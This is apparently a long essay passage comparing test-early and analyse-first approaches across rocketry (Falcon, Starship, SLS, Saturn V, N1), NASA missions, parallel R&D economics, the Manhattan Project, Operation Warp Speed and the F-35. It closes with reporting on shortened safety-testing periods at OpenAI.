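Falcon 9, the successor to Falcon 1, reached orbit on its first launch in 2010, after SpaceX had fired the complete first stage on the ground. By 30 November 2026, Falcon 9 and the larger Falcon Heavy had flown 721 times, with 718 full successes, one partial failure and two losses in flight. Another Falcon 9 exploded on the pad in 2016 while crews were fuelling it for a test. Three of these four problems occurred before 2020, by which time the two rockets had flown 80 times. SpaceX has lost one mission in the 641 launches since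 then.

It is hard to say how much of this reliability comes from early failures. SpaceX has made 651 flights with one version of Falcon 9, and any manufacturer that repeats a design so often has many chances to notice a weak part before it causes a loss.

SpaceX's clearest success with iterative testing is landing its boosters. Other companies let the booster, or first stage, fall into the sea after use. SpaceX tried to land its boosters, and many crashed before the first success in December 2015. The customer's satellite was already on its way, so each crash destroyed only a stage that SpaceX would otherwise have thrown away. From 2020 to 2022, Falcon 9 boosters landed on 111 of 117 flights.

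### Starship's fifteen flights

Starship is much larger, and SpaceX intends to reuse both stages, the booster and an upper stage called the ship. Prototypes of the ship began making short flights in 2019. The complete rocket first flew in April 2023 and had flown 15 times by early December 2026.

| Year | Flights | Successes | Failures | Both stages came down under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
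| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

"Success" is defined generously here and includes the March 2024 flight, in which SpaceX lost both stages on the way down. The standard in the last column is stricter, although reports differ on whether the booster from the November 2026 flight came down intact.

On the first flight, the engines tore up the concrete beneath the launch mount. SpaceX had started building a water-cooled steel plate to protect the ground three months earlier. Elon Musk said afterwards that the plate had not been ready in time and that the company had wrongly expected the concrete to survive one launch. SpaceX flew without a safeguard it was already building, so the damage was more the result of a shortcut than a new lesson from testing. The next flight came seven months later.

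Results improved through 2024, and in October the launch tower caught a returning booster in its mechanical arms. SpaceX then introduced a new version of the ship and lost the first three. In January 2025, vibration several times stronger than in ground tests caused propellant leaks and a fire. Seven weeks later SpaceX lost the next ship at almost the same point in its climb, but traced that loss to an engine fault. In May the third ship reached its planned speed but leaked fuel, lost control and broke up on re-entry. Another exploded on a test stand in June, delaying the next flight by about two months. The version then made two successful flights before SpaceX retired it.

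Failures do not necessarily decline steadily, because a redesign can introduce new faults while removing old ones. Testing early and failing often has also not made Starship's schedule reliable. In November 2024 a SpaceX manager hoped for as many as 25 launches in 2025 and a first catch of the ship within about six months. SpaceX launched five times in 2025, and the catch took two years.

A third version began flying in May 2026. On 28 September it became the first Starship to reach orbit, although one of the ship's six engines shut down early during the climb. SpaceX had said that it would continue to orbit only if the vehicle was healthy, and its commentator announced that the ship would not attempt orbit. Foust reports that controllers decided to go ahead about ten minutes later because they did not need the failed engine for the rest of the mission.

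The ship released 26 working satellites. SpaceX then brought it down "out of an abundance of caution" after fewer than two of the planned six orbits, according to *SpaceX's Starship ends orbital debut flight early* (Tan, 2026). SpaceX gave up some of its test goals to end the flight early, which is better evidence of care than the good outcome. That outcome does not prove that continuing to orbit was wise.

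On the following flight, the ship deployed another 26 satellites, spent most of a day in space and returned to Texas on 14 November. The launch tower caught it, the first time a tower had caught a ship, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). The tower was also meant to catch the booster, but the booster came down offshore. SpaceX has not yet reflown a ship that returned from orbit, transferred propellant between two ships in space or carried a person on Starship.

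### The Space Launch System

NASA took the more traditional approach with the Space Launch System, or SLS. Engineers analysed the design, tested the parts on the ground and tried to make the first flight work. In January 2021 they fired the complete core stage on a test stand. The engines shut down after about one minute of a planned eight-minute firing, but the stage was intact, and a second firing in March ran for the full planned time.

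| | Space Launch System | Starship |
|---|---|---|
| Start of development | November 2011 | First prototype flights in 2019, design work earlier |
| First flight | November 2022 | April 2023 |
| First flight succeeded | Yes | No |
| First reached orbit | November 2022 | September 2026 |
| Flights by early December 2026 | 2 | 15 |
| Flights with a crew | 1 | 0 |
| Reported spending | $23.8 billion through 2022 | Over $15 billion |

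SLS was six years behind its first target of the end of 2016, according to *NASA's Artemis moon rocket will cost $6 billion more than planned*. The spending figures come from a 2023 report by NASA's inspector general, *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts*, and from a stock-market filing that Roulette and Wang quote.

On these numbers, SLS took 11 years from the start of development to reach orbit. Starship took seven years from its first prototype flights, but longer than SLS if counted from 2012, when SpaceX was already working on its engine. Time to orbit is also a questionable measure, because SpaceX deliberately kept Starship's first 13 flights below orbital speed. It could probably have put something into orbit much sooner if that had been its only aim.

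The rockets also have different jobs. NASA discards each SLS after one flight, whereas much of Starship's trouble has come from trying to recover both stages. Their costs are hard to compare too. NASA is paying SpaceX a fixed price for a version of Starship that will land astronauts on the Moon, as NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* describes, so any overrun on that contract falls mainly on SpaceX.

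The difficulty of reusing Space Shuttle equipment seems to explain more of the delay to SLS than careful analysis does. Congress told NASA to reuse the equipment, expecting this to save time, but fitting old parts to a new rocket proved much harder than planned. NASA OIG found about $6 billion in extra costs and more than six years of delay on the engine and booster contracts alone. NASA was also producing engines and boosters while still developing them, contrary to its own guidance, so SLS is not a clear example of finishing the analysis before building.

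Two successful flights are also weak evidence of reliability, and even in a careful programme, engineers learn things from flying. On the first SLS mission, the heat shield of the empty Orion capsule lost material in more than 100 places, which engineers had not expected from ground tests. NASA took about two years to explain the damage. It then changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere for the second flight, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

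Engineers also get few chances to use what they learn when their rockets rarely fly. NASA plans to cancel or repurpose four related systems with contracts worth $5.9 billion, including a new upper stage for SLS, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), so some of that equipment may never fly.

### Saturn V and N1

The Moon race of the 1960s included two rockets whose builders tested all the stages together in flight, with opposite results.

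Wernher von Braun's team had planned to introduce the Saturn V one stage at a time, starting with a live first stage and dummy upper stages. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of NASA's human spaceflight office, told them to fly every stage live from the first launch. This was less reckless than it sounds, because engineers would learn the same thing from a first-stage failure whether or not the upper stages were real, and the only extra loss would be the upper stages. If the first stage worked, they could test the second on the same flight. The original plan would have used a whole first stage for each step and taken more launches.

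After Mueller's decision, NASA still fired the Saturn V's stages on test stands before flight, and one of the rocket's second stages was destroyed in an explosion there in 1966. The first complete rocket flew successfully in November 1967.

The second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, had serious malfunctions. The rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines shut down, and the third stage would not restart. Engineers traced part of the trouble to a flexible fuel line that had vibrated until it broke in the vacuum of space. In ground tests, frost and liquefied air had formed around the cold line and damped the vibration. They confirmed the cause in a vacuum chamber and redesigned the line. They also found that crossed wires had shut down a healthy engine along with a faulty one. The next Saturn V carried Apollo 8's crew to the Moon eight months later.

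The Soviet N1 had 30 engines in its first stage, and its builders never fired the whole stage before flight, having chosen not to build a test stand big enough for it. They also could not test-fire an engine and then install it, because some of its parts worked only once, so they tested samples from each batch and flew the other engines untested.

If each of a rocket's 30 engines has a 1 per cent chance of failing, at least one will fail on 26 per cent of flights. The rocket can survive if the failure stays within one engine. Testing engines one at a time does not show whether a fire in one engine would spread to its neighbours, or whether the control system would then shut down the right ones.

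All four N1 launches failed before the first stage separated. In February 1969 a fire broke out, and the control system shut down every engine about a minute into the flight. In July an engine exploded just after liftoff, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The third launch came nearly two years later, in June 1971, and the rocket rolled out of control. The fourth, in November 1972, failed seconds before the first stage was due to separate. The Soviet government stopped the programme in 1974. By then, engineers were preparing another rocket and had new engines that they could test-fire before installing.

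A fifth N1 might have worked, just as Falcon 1 succeeded after repeated failures. But the N1's four attempts took almost four years, and engineers were using whole rockets to find faults that a test stand could have revealed. Starship is often compared to the N1 because its booster has 33 engines, but SpaceX fires each engine individually and then fires the whole booster on the ground before flight.

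### "Faster, better, cheaper"

In the 1990s, NASA administrator Daniel Goldin wanted many small, inexpensive missions instead of a few large ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". He accepted that some would fail. Howard McCurdy, who wrote a history of the policy, counted 16 missions, of which ten succeeded and six failed. Mars Pathfinder, which put a small rover on Mars in 1997, was one of the successes.

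A success rate of 62.5 per cent may be acceptable if the missions are cheap enough. If a more careful version would succeed 95 per cent of the time, the cheap mission costs less per success when its price is below about 66 per cent of the careful one's (0.625 ÷ 0.95). This calculation treats missions as interchangeable, but a scientist whose instrument crashed may not get another.

Most of the damage to the policy came in 1999, when NASA lost two Mars spacecraft within three months. Mars Climate Orbiter flew too close to the planet because one team's software gave results in imperial units where another team expected metric ones. Mars Polar Lander then vanished during its descent. Investigators thought its software had probably registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too high. They could not be sure, because the project had saved money and mass by leaving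 out the means to transmit data during the descent.

An independent review found that the two projects were underfunded by at least 30 per cent. They also had little chance to learn from each other, because NASA had launched the two spacecraft about three weeks apart. By the time the orbiter failed, the lander was most of the way to Mars and engineers could no longer alter its hardware. The next good launch opportunity did not come until 2001, because Earth and Mars line up about every 26 months.

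### When an early failure saves time

The example at the start of this section assumed that engineers always find the fault, so that the next flight works. Suppose instead that they learn nothing and every flight carries the same risk p. The average number of failures before the first success is then p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1.5 for a 60 per cent risk and 0.25 for a 20 per cent risk. Flying now is quicker only if

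(1.5 − 0.25) × L < 12, or L < 9.6 months

The longest delay the team can accept per failure drops from 30 months to less than ten. A real programme lies between these extremes, depending on how much the team learns from each failure.

Engineers therefore need to be able to see the fault, and SpaceX spends a good deal on collecting that evidence. In May 2026 a Starship released two satellites that filmed its heat shield in space, and after the July flight a salvage crew recovered the ship from the Indian Ocean. Engineers had no such evidence from Mars Polar Lander, so they learned much less from its loss than they might have.

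Engineers also need enough time to find and correct the cause of a failure before the next attempt. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let SpaceX fly in March 2025 while the investigation of the January loss was still open. If SpaceX was right that the January and March losses had different causes, finishing that investigation might not have saved the March ship, but more time on the ground might have exposed the engine fault. After the flight of May 2026, the FAA closed its investigation before the next attempt, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026). The July booster got much further in its return than the May booster, which had failed early, but it still hit the water too fast.

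Deadline pressure can undo the advantage of testing early, because a team that must fly again by a certain date may settle for the first plausible explanation for a failure. SpaceX usually lets its dates slip. In early August 2026, Musk said that the next flight would try to bring the ship back to the tower, but SpaceX later put off both the flight and the catch. The Mars teams could not let their dates slip in this way, because missing a launch opportunity would have delayed them by two years.

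### People below and people aboard

All of this covers only the time and money of the organisation that flies the rocket. A failure can also harm people who gain nothing from the test, and a company that ignores that harm will fly too soon.

Starship's first launch in 2023 threw chunks of concrete across the surrounding land, spread dust over several miles and started a fire in a state park. The system meant to destroy a stray rocket fired, but the vehicle stayed in one piece for another 40 seconds. That delay was more serious than the engine failures, because engineers rely on this system to contain every other fault.

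In January 2025, debris from SpaceX's Starship fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a car. Airliners had to divert or circle outside the danger area. After another Starship was lost in March, the FAA counted about 240 disrupted flights, including 28 diversions, and several Florida airports stopped departures for a time. Nobody was hurt either time, partly by luck. For the May flight, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the hazard area and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours. These changes made the test safer, but airlines still had to route aircraft around the hazard area.

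FAA rules at the time limited expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. At that limit, 25 launches a year would be expected to cause about one casualty every 400 years. The rule's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates, which are least certain for a new rocket.

Bringing the ship back to Texas added a new danger because it crosses land on the way. If it broke up over people, Musk said, "our popularity would diminish very rapidly". For the November flight, SpaceX chose several areas of ocean beforehand where it could bring the ship down. According to *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026), SpaceX planned to return the ship to the tower only if controllers found the essential systems healthy. This plan keeps a failure contained if the fault appears in orbit, but controllers have far fewer options if the fault first appears during re-entry.

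Once a crew is aboard, engineers can no longer treat the loss of a vehicle as a useful result, and iterative deployment of AI puts users in a position similar to the crew's from the start. Rocket engineers therefore need to find the dangerous faults on uncrewed flights, so those flights must include the parts that a crew will depend on. But NASA's inspector general warned in March 2026 that the Starship Moon lander's uncrewed landing test is not required to include the life-support system, the airlocks or the elevator, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026).

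The elevator will carry astronauts 115 feet (35 metres) between the cabin and the lunar surface, and they currently have no other way back up if it fails. SpaceX would learn nothing about the elevator from losing Starships that did not carry one. Leaving out life support also means that engineers will not see how Moon dust affects its seals and filters. NASA officials told the auditors that they had weighed risk, cost and schedule when they decided to omit it.

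## Pursuing several approaches at once and building before tests are finished

SpaceX flies one test rocket after another, so each failure delays the next attempt. A project with enough money can instead develop several designs at once, or pay for a factory before anyone knows whether the product works. Neither method requires skipping a test. The time saved may not be worth the money, though, and a single mistake can sometimes ruin all the designs.

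### The value of another approach

If each of n approaches has a probability p of working, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, then

probability that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one approach fails, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n fail. If each approach has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent with two approaches and 87.5 per cent with three. A fourth costs as much as the first but adds only about six percentage points.

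Real approaches are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a shared flaw that defeats all of them, such as a wrong assumption about the physics. If each approach still has an even chance overall, it must work 62.5 per cent of the time when the flaw is absent. The chance that at least one of three works is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) = 75.8%

This is barely better than two independent approaches, and adding more approaches with the same flaw could not raise it above 80 per cent. A third approach with only a 30 per cent chance of working would help more if it did not share the flaw, bringing the total to 78.1 per cent.

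Shared flaws are most likely when one organisation runs all the approaches. Scherer notes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) that an organisation may favour certain broad technical ideas, which makes its parallel trials more alike than they look.

### When two prototypes cost less than one

The economist Richard Nelson argued for parallel development while at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In an example he published in 1961, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good.

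With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 36 per cent, and the expected cost is $88 million. The second prototype adds $10 million but saves $12 million on average by making an expensive repair less likely.

Scherer, an economist who worked on the same problem, points out that Nelson left out the option of building a prototype, abandoning it if it is poor, and starting again. The table adds this option, with a limit of three prototypes. The last column uses Nelson's figure of a $1 million loss for each month of delay.

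| Plan | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 | $140.4m |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4m | 65.7 | $146.1m |

Pursuing three approaches at once is best if delay costs $1 million a month. If delay costs less than about $540,000 a month, trying up to three approaches one after another is cheaper than pursuing three at once.

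The result also depends on prototypes being cheap. If each cost $30 million, the second would add $18 million to the expected cost and save about seven months. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) therefore recommends parallel development when the technical advance is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

According to Scherer, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Speeding up a slow project can save money because it pays staff and rent for fewer years. Scherer's diagram of time and cost is consistent with this up to a point, beyond which going faster costs more.

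### Testing everything at once or in turn

A team with several candidate designs also has to decide how many to test at once. Testing them in turn lets the team learn from each result and stop when it finds a good design, but every round takes time. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models this choice by assigning a cost to each test and a cost of delay to each round.

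Suppose exactly one of ten designs is right, all ten are equally likely, and a test costs $1 million. The table compares three plans.

| Plan | Expected tests | Expected rounds | Total if a round of delay costs $50,000 | Total if it costs $1m | Total if it costs $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 10 | 1 | $10.1m | $11.0m | $30.0m |
| Batches of 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 6.5 | 2 | $6.6m | $8.5m | $46.5m |
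| One at a time | 5.5 | 5.5 | $5.8m | $11.0m | $115.5m |

It is better to test designs one at a time when tests are expensive, and all at once when delays are expensive. In between, testing in successive batches is best. The batches of four, three, two and one come from Loch and colleagues' formula when a test costs the same as a round of delay. If some designs are more likely to be right than others, the team should test those first.

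Scherer also found that running experiments in two successive batches, instead of all at once, can raise expected profit substantially. In one of his calculations, each experiment has a 1 per cent chance of success. If a firm must run all its experiments in one year, it does best with 108 and has a 66 per cent chance of success. If it can spread them over two years, and skip the second batch when the first succeeds, it does best by planning 174, which raises the chance to 83 per cent. The work then takes 1.4 years on average instead of one. Adding a third or fourth year makes little further difference to profit.

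These calculations assume that a failed test only eliminates a candidate. If it also suggests what to try next, the case for testing candidates one at a time is stronger. But teams working in parallel can sometimes borrow from each other. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) adds that a second approach can be worth continuing for a while just for the better information it gives managers before they choose.

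The best approach is less clear when tests are unreliable. In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues argued that unreliable tests favour parallel work, because a team that doesn't wait for the results misses little information. The abstract of the published version, *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, concludes the opposite, so managers should probably not rely on either version.

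Teams can also save time by testing parts of one product in parallel, provided the parts do not affect one another. With ten independent parts and three options for each, 30 tests cover every option. If every part affects every other, there are 59,049 combinations to test. Safety often depends on such interactions, as when the two stages of SpaceX's third Falcon 1 collided.

### The Manhattan Project

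The American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War needed either enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody knew how to make enough of either. According to Scherer, the authorities began by backing five methods, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four into production.

Choosing only one method would have been risky. In December 1941, planners thought gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge were the best methods. The centrifuge proved too difficult to develop, and they cancelled its plant in November 1942. The ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation began as alternatives but were eventually used together to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

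Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, also worked on two ways of setting off a bomb. A gun would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In an implosion bomb, explosives would squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The gun seemed much simpler, so the laboratory at first planned to use it for both materials and had a small team work on implosion.

In the spring of 1944, the physicist Emilio Segrè and colleagues examined the first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously far more often than those in the tiny samples they had studied before. In a gun-type bomb, the neutrons released by this splitting would start the chain reaction while the two pieces of plutonium were still coming together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. No practical gun was fast enough to prevent this. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun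 in July and reorganised itself around implosion in August. It tested an implosion bomb successfully in July 1945, and the United States dropped another on Nagasaki the following month.

Implosion, the second design, rescued the plutonium programme because it brings the material together much faster than a gun can. Plutonium gives off far more stray neutrons than uranium, so a gun was too slow for plutonium but still worked for uranium. Two rival teams designing plutonium guns would both have failed for that reason.

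The project also started building before its tests were finished. It began constructing the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, in 1943, before anyone could examine plutonium from a reactor. Without implosion, Hanford would have produced material for a bomb that did not work. The first large reactor there shut down soon after it started in September 1944 because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing too many neutrons. The physicists had asked for 1,500 fuel tubes, but the builder, DuPont, had added 504 more as a margin, and loading the extra tubes solved the problem.

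Despite the programme's funding, the United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete one, partly because it had so little enriched uranium. Few projects could afford to copy the programme's approach. It cost about $2 billion at the time, and its leaders were willing to spend almost anything for speed because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first.

### Operation Warp Speed

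In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get a COVID-19 vaccine to the public within months. It backed six main candidates, two for each of three technologies:

- Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein.
- Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions.
- Novavax and Sanofi–GSK injected the protein itself.

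This protected the programme against the failure of any one technology, but all six candidates targeted the same "spike" protein on the surface of the coronavirus. If immunity to that protein had not prevented disease, all six would probably have failed.

Vaccine developers usually finish one phase of trials and study the results before paying for the next. Moderna overlapped the phases for its Covid-19 vaccine. It gave the vaccine to its first volunteers in March 2020, while animal studies were still under way. It started a larger phase 2 trial in May, before it had finished following up the first group, and phase 3 in July, while still monitoring the phase 2 volunteers. It still used early safety and immune results to guide each step.

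The phase 3 trials kept their full size and their placebo groups. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer about 44,000, and both assigned participants at random to vaccine or placebo. The FDA asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose before it would consider emergency authorisation. This is shorter than the follow-up for an ordinary licence, so the programme saved some time by accepting less evidence at first. A longer trial would have shown more about how long protection lasts. It would have helped little in finding reactions that affect one person in 100,000, because a trial that vaccinates 15,000 people has only about a 14 per cent chance of including even one such case.

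Starting manufacturing early saved the most time. The government paid for factory space, equipment and hundreds of millions of doses before the phase 3 results were known. It committed up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, $1.6 billion to Novavax and up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine was authorised. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, and vaccination began three days later. Moderna's authorisation followed within a week.

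The other candidates had mixed results. Johnson & Johnson won authorisation in February 2021, though the FDA later restricted its vaccine because of rare blood clots. Novavax had manufacturing problems and did not win authorisation until July 2022. Sanofi and GSK found a weak immune response in older people, which they traced to too little of the active ingredient, and had to reformulate. Neither their vaccine nor AstraZeneca's won US authorisation, although many other countries used AstraZeneca's. Merck, which was not among the main six, dropped two candidates in January 2021 after poor early results.

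If the government had backed only Sanofi and GSK, an experienced partnership using an established technology, Americans would have waited much longer. But money explains only part of the speed. Scientists had already studied the spike proteins of related viruses for years. The pandemic also shortened the trials, because researchers can tell sooner whether a vaccine prevents a disease when more people are catching it.

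### Two vaccines in one factory

In June 2020 the government agreed to pay Emergent BioSolutions $628 million, mostly to reserve space at its plant in Baltimore. The plant made the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 Johnson & Johnson found in its checks that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of its own vaccine large enough for up to 15 million doses.

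FDA inspectors then found that staff were poorly trained, cleaning was inadequate and the plant had not properly investigated the contamination. Production stopped for more than three months. House investigators reported in 2022 that material for nearly 400 million doses had been destroyed because of the plant's quality problems, and that Emergent had tried to hide some of those problems from inspectors.

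Haste probably contributed, since the plant had to hire staff and begin making two new products within months. But some of the weaknesses were older. FDA inspectors had criticised the plant before the contract, and a government review in June 2020 warned that it lacked enough trained staff. Using one factory for both vaccines also meant that a single failure there could affect two supposedly separate candidates.

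The contaminated batch did not reach patients. The FDA had not yet authorised the plant, so the Johnson & Johnson doses Americans were receiving came from the Netherlands. The error wasted money and delayed supplies, but the remaining checks kept it from harming anyone in the United States.

### The F-35 fighter

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US armed forces and their allies. Production began in 2006, long before testing was complete. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compared the planned purchases with the planned tests.

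| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft bought so far | 30 | 62 | 132 | 241 | 360 | 506 |
| Flight tests completed | 2% | 9% | 34% | 62% | 88% | 100% |

If tests revealed faults at a steady rate, the Pentagon would have bought an average of more than 200 aircraft by the time each fault was found.

Testing then fell behind even this plan. In 2012 GAO reported that it was only about one-fifth complete, and blamed most of the programme's instability on the overlap between development, testing and production. By then the Pentagon had cut its planned purchases through 2017 from 1,591 aircraft to 365. GAO also reported that year that correcting faults in aircraft already in production had cost at least $373 million. By 2013 it expected such rework to cost $1.7 billion over ten years of production.

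That is a small sum for a programme with an estimated cost of nearly $396 billion, and it might have been worth the money if concurrency had delivered fully working fighters several years early. But the original development programme finished more than a decade late, in March 2024. Concurrency is not the only reason for the delay, and nobody can say how long the programme would have taken if it had tested first, because there was no second F-35 programme to compare it with.

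Defense One (2022) quoted GAO's warning that the Pentagon was buying up to 152 aircraft a year while the programme was still years behind on development, and that each extra aircraft added to the possible repair bill.

The latest public audit of production is GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has blocked publication of the 2026 edition. In the 2025 audit, GAO counted 830 major ways in which aircraft had departed from the contract's specifications. Of these, 475 were still unresolved in March 2025, some after 15 years. They include parts that crack, corrode or wear out too early. Programme officials said the departures were largely due to concurrency, and that testers had found many of them in durability tests, which simulate years of use. The officials also said most were low risk, but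 could not produce data to support this. In June 2025 the programme requested over $283 million, partly to correct some of the defects.

The programme repeated the pattern with an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3. Lockheed kept building aircraft with the new hardware before the software was finished. All 110 aircraft it delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, and GAO names the upgrade as the main cause. Combat-capable aircraft with the upgrade were about three years behind schedule. A new radar is also late, and Lockheed has delivered six aircraft to the Marine Corps without one, according to Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars*.

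These problems affect the fleet's readiness. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 per cent in 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025. Air Force officials attributed the latest decline partly to new aircraft that arrived unfit for missions because of the software delays, and partly to scarce parts and corrosion work. Several versions of the aircraft are now in service, and each needs its own parts and maintenance.

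### Discarding doses and repairing aircraft

Making a vaccine before the trial results are known is also a form of concurrency. If a Warp Speed candidate failed, the government would throw away the doses and lose the money it had spent on them. A fighter, however, is not scrapped when a test reveals a crack. The fault stays in the aircraft until someone repairs it, and squadrons may already be flying them.

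Building early is therefore safest when the product is cheap to discard and nobody uses it until the tests are complete. It can be hard to keep a product out of use, because whoever must approve it comes under more pressure as the finished stock grows. By July 2024, Lockheed was at risk of having more than 100 F-35s parked at its sites, waiting for software. Officials considered this too risky and began accepting aircraft that could not be used in combat, while withholding about $5 million per aircraft. By May 2025 they had accepted 174, which the services used for training. In 2020 the FDA faced a growing stock of vaccines, a pandemic and objections from the White House, but it kept its requirement for two months of follow-up.

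The Pentagon is now trying to buy weapons faster through a scheme that aims to deliver results within five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the scheme between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, which has made it harder to deliver on time. GAO recommends that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon has agreed. Separate development costs extra, but it means that a failed component doesn't have to delay the whole weapon or be built into hundreds of finished ones.

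## Testing time and safety failures at AI laboratories

Government auditors publish how much of the F-35's testing is complete, so anyone can compare it with the number of aircraft already bought. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent auditor. Most of what outsiders know about how long these companies test their models comes from leaks, former employees and the companies themselves.

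### From six months to a few days

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for its chatbot ChatGPT. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team said that they had enough time to finish the tests, but that doing them in a week was not the best approach. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

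If the report is right, this was plainly deadline pressure, because the date was set before the tests were run. It is much less clear that the pressure did any harm, because the sources did not identify a danger the tests had missed.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), resigned in the same month. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike complained that safety had come second to new products. He was criticizing the company's general priorities, not the testing of one model.

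In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had similarly shortened testing of its o3 model. Testers had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its 2023 release, according to a summary of the report in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless" because more powerful models require more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

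OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can make up for lost days, but only for some faults. Suppose ten people test a model and come across faults at random. The chance that they find a particular fault is

1 − exp(−t ÷ T)

where t is the number of tester-days available and T is the average number needed to find that fault.

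| Average work needed to find the fault | Chance of finding it in one week (50 tester-days) | Chance of finding it in six months (1,300 tester-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tester-days | 99% | almost 100% |
| 100 tester-days | 39% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 tester-days | 5% | 73% |

With these invented numbers, cutting testing from six months to a week barely changes the chance of finding an obvious fault but greatly reduces the chance of finding an obscure one. Software could restore the original odds by probing the model 26 times as fast as a person, provided it could recognise the fault. But engineers write automated tests for problems they have already thought of, which often excludes the obscure faults.

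The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was far more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, so testers probably had to invent many tests that they could later reuse. And the six months may include weeks with little testing.

Other complaints in the Financial Times report were about what OpenAI tested, not how long testing took. One was that the company tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

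The other, more serious complaint is that OpenAI did not fully keep a commitment on testing for misuse. It had committed to giving models extra training on dangerous subjects, to learn what a determined criminal could get out of them, but sources said it had done this only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard required the procedure and that it documented its methods openly. If the sources are right, OpenAI took a shortcut, because automating tests does not make up for skipping one.

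OpenAI did run such a test later in 2025, on its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed it in response, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025). The company was evidently willing to take this time before a release it could not reverse.

### Testing time in late 2026

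It is hard to say whether testers have more time now. OpenAI's description of its work with outside testers sets no minimum number of days, though it does list what testers receive, such as early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some, access to the model's written reasoning. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish. These are normal precautions for an unreleased product, but they may be one reason complaints about short testing have come from anonymous sources.

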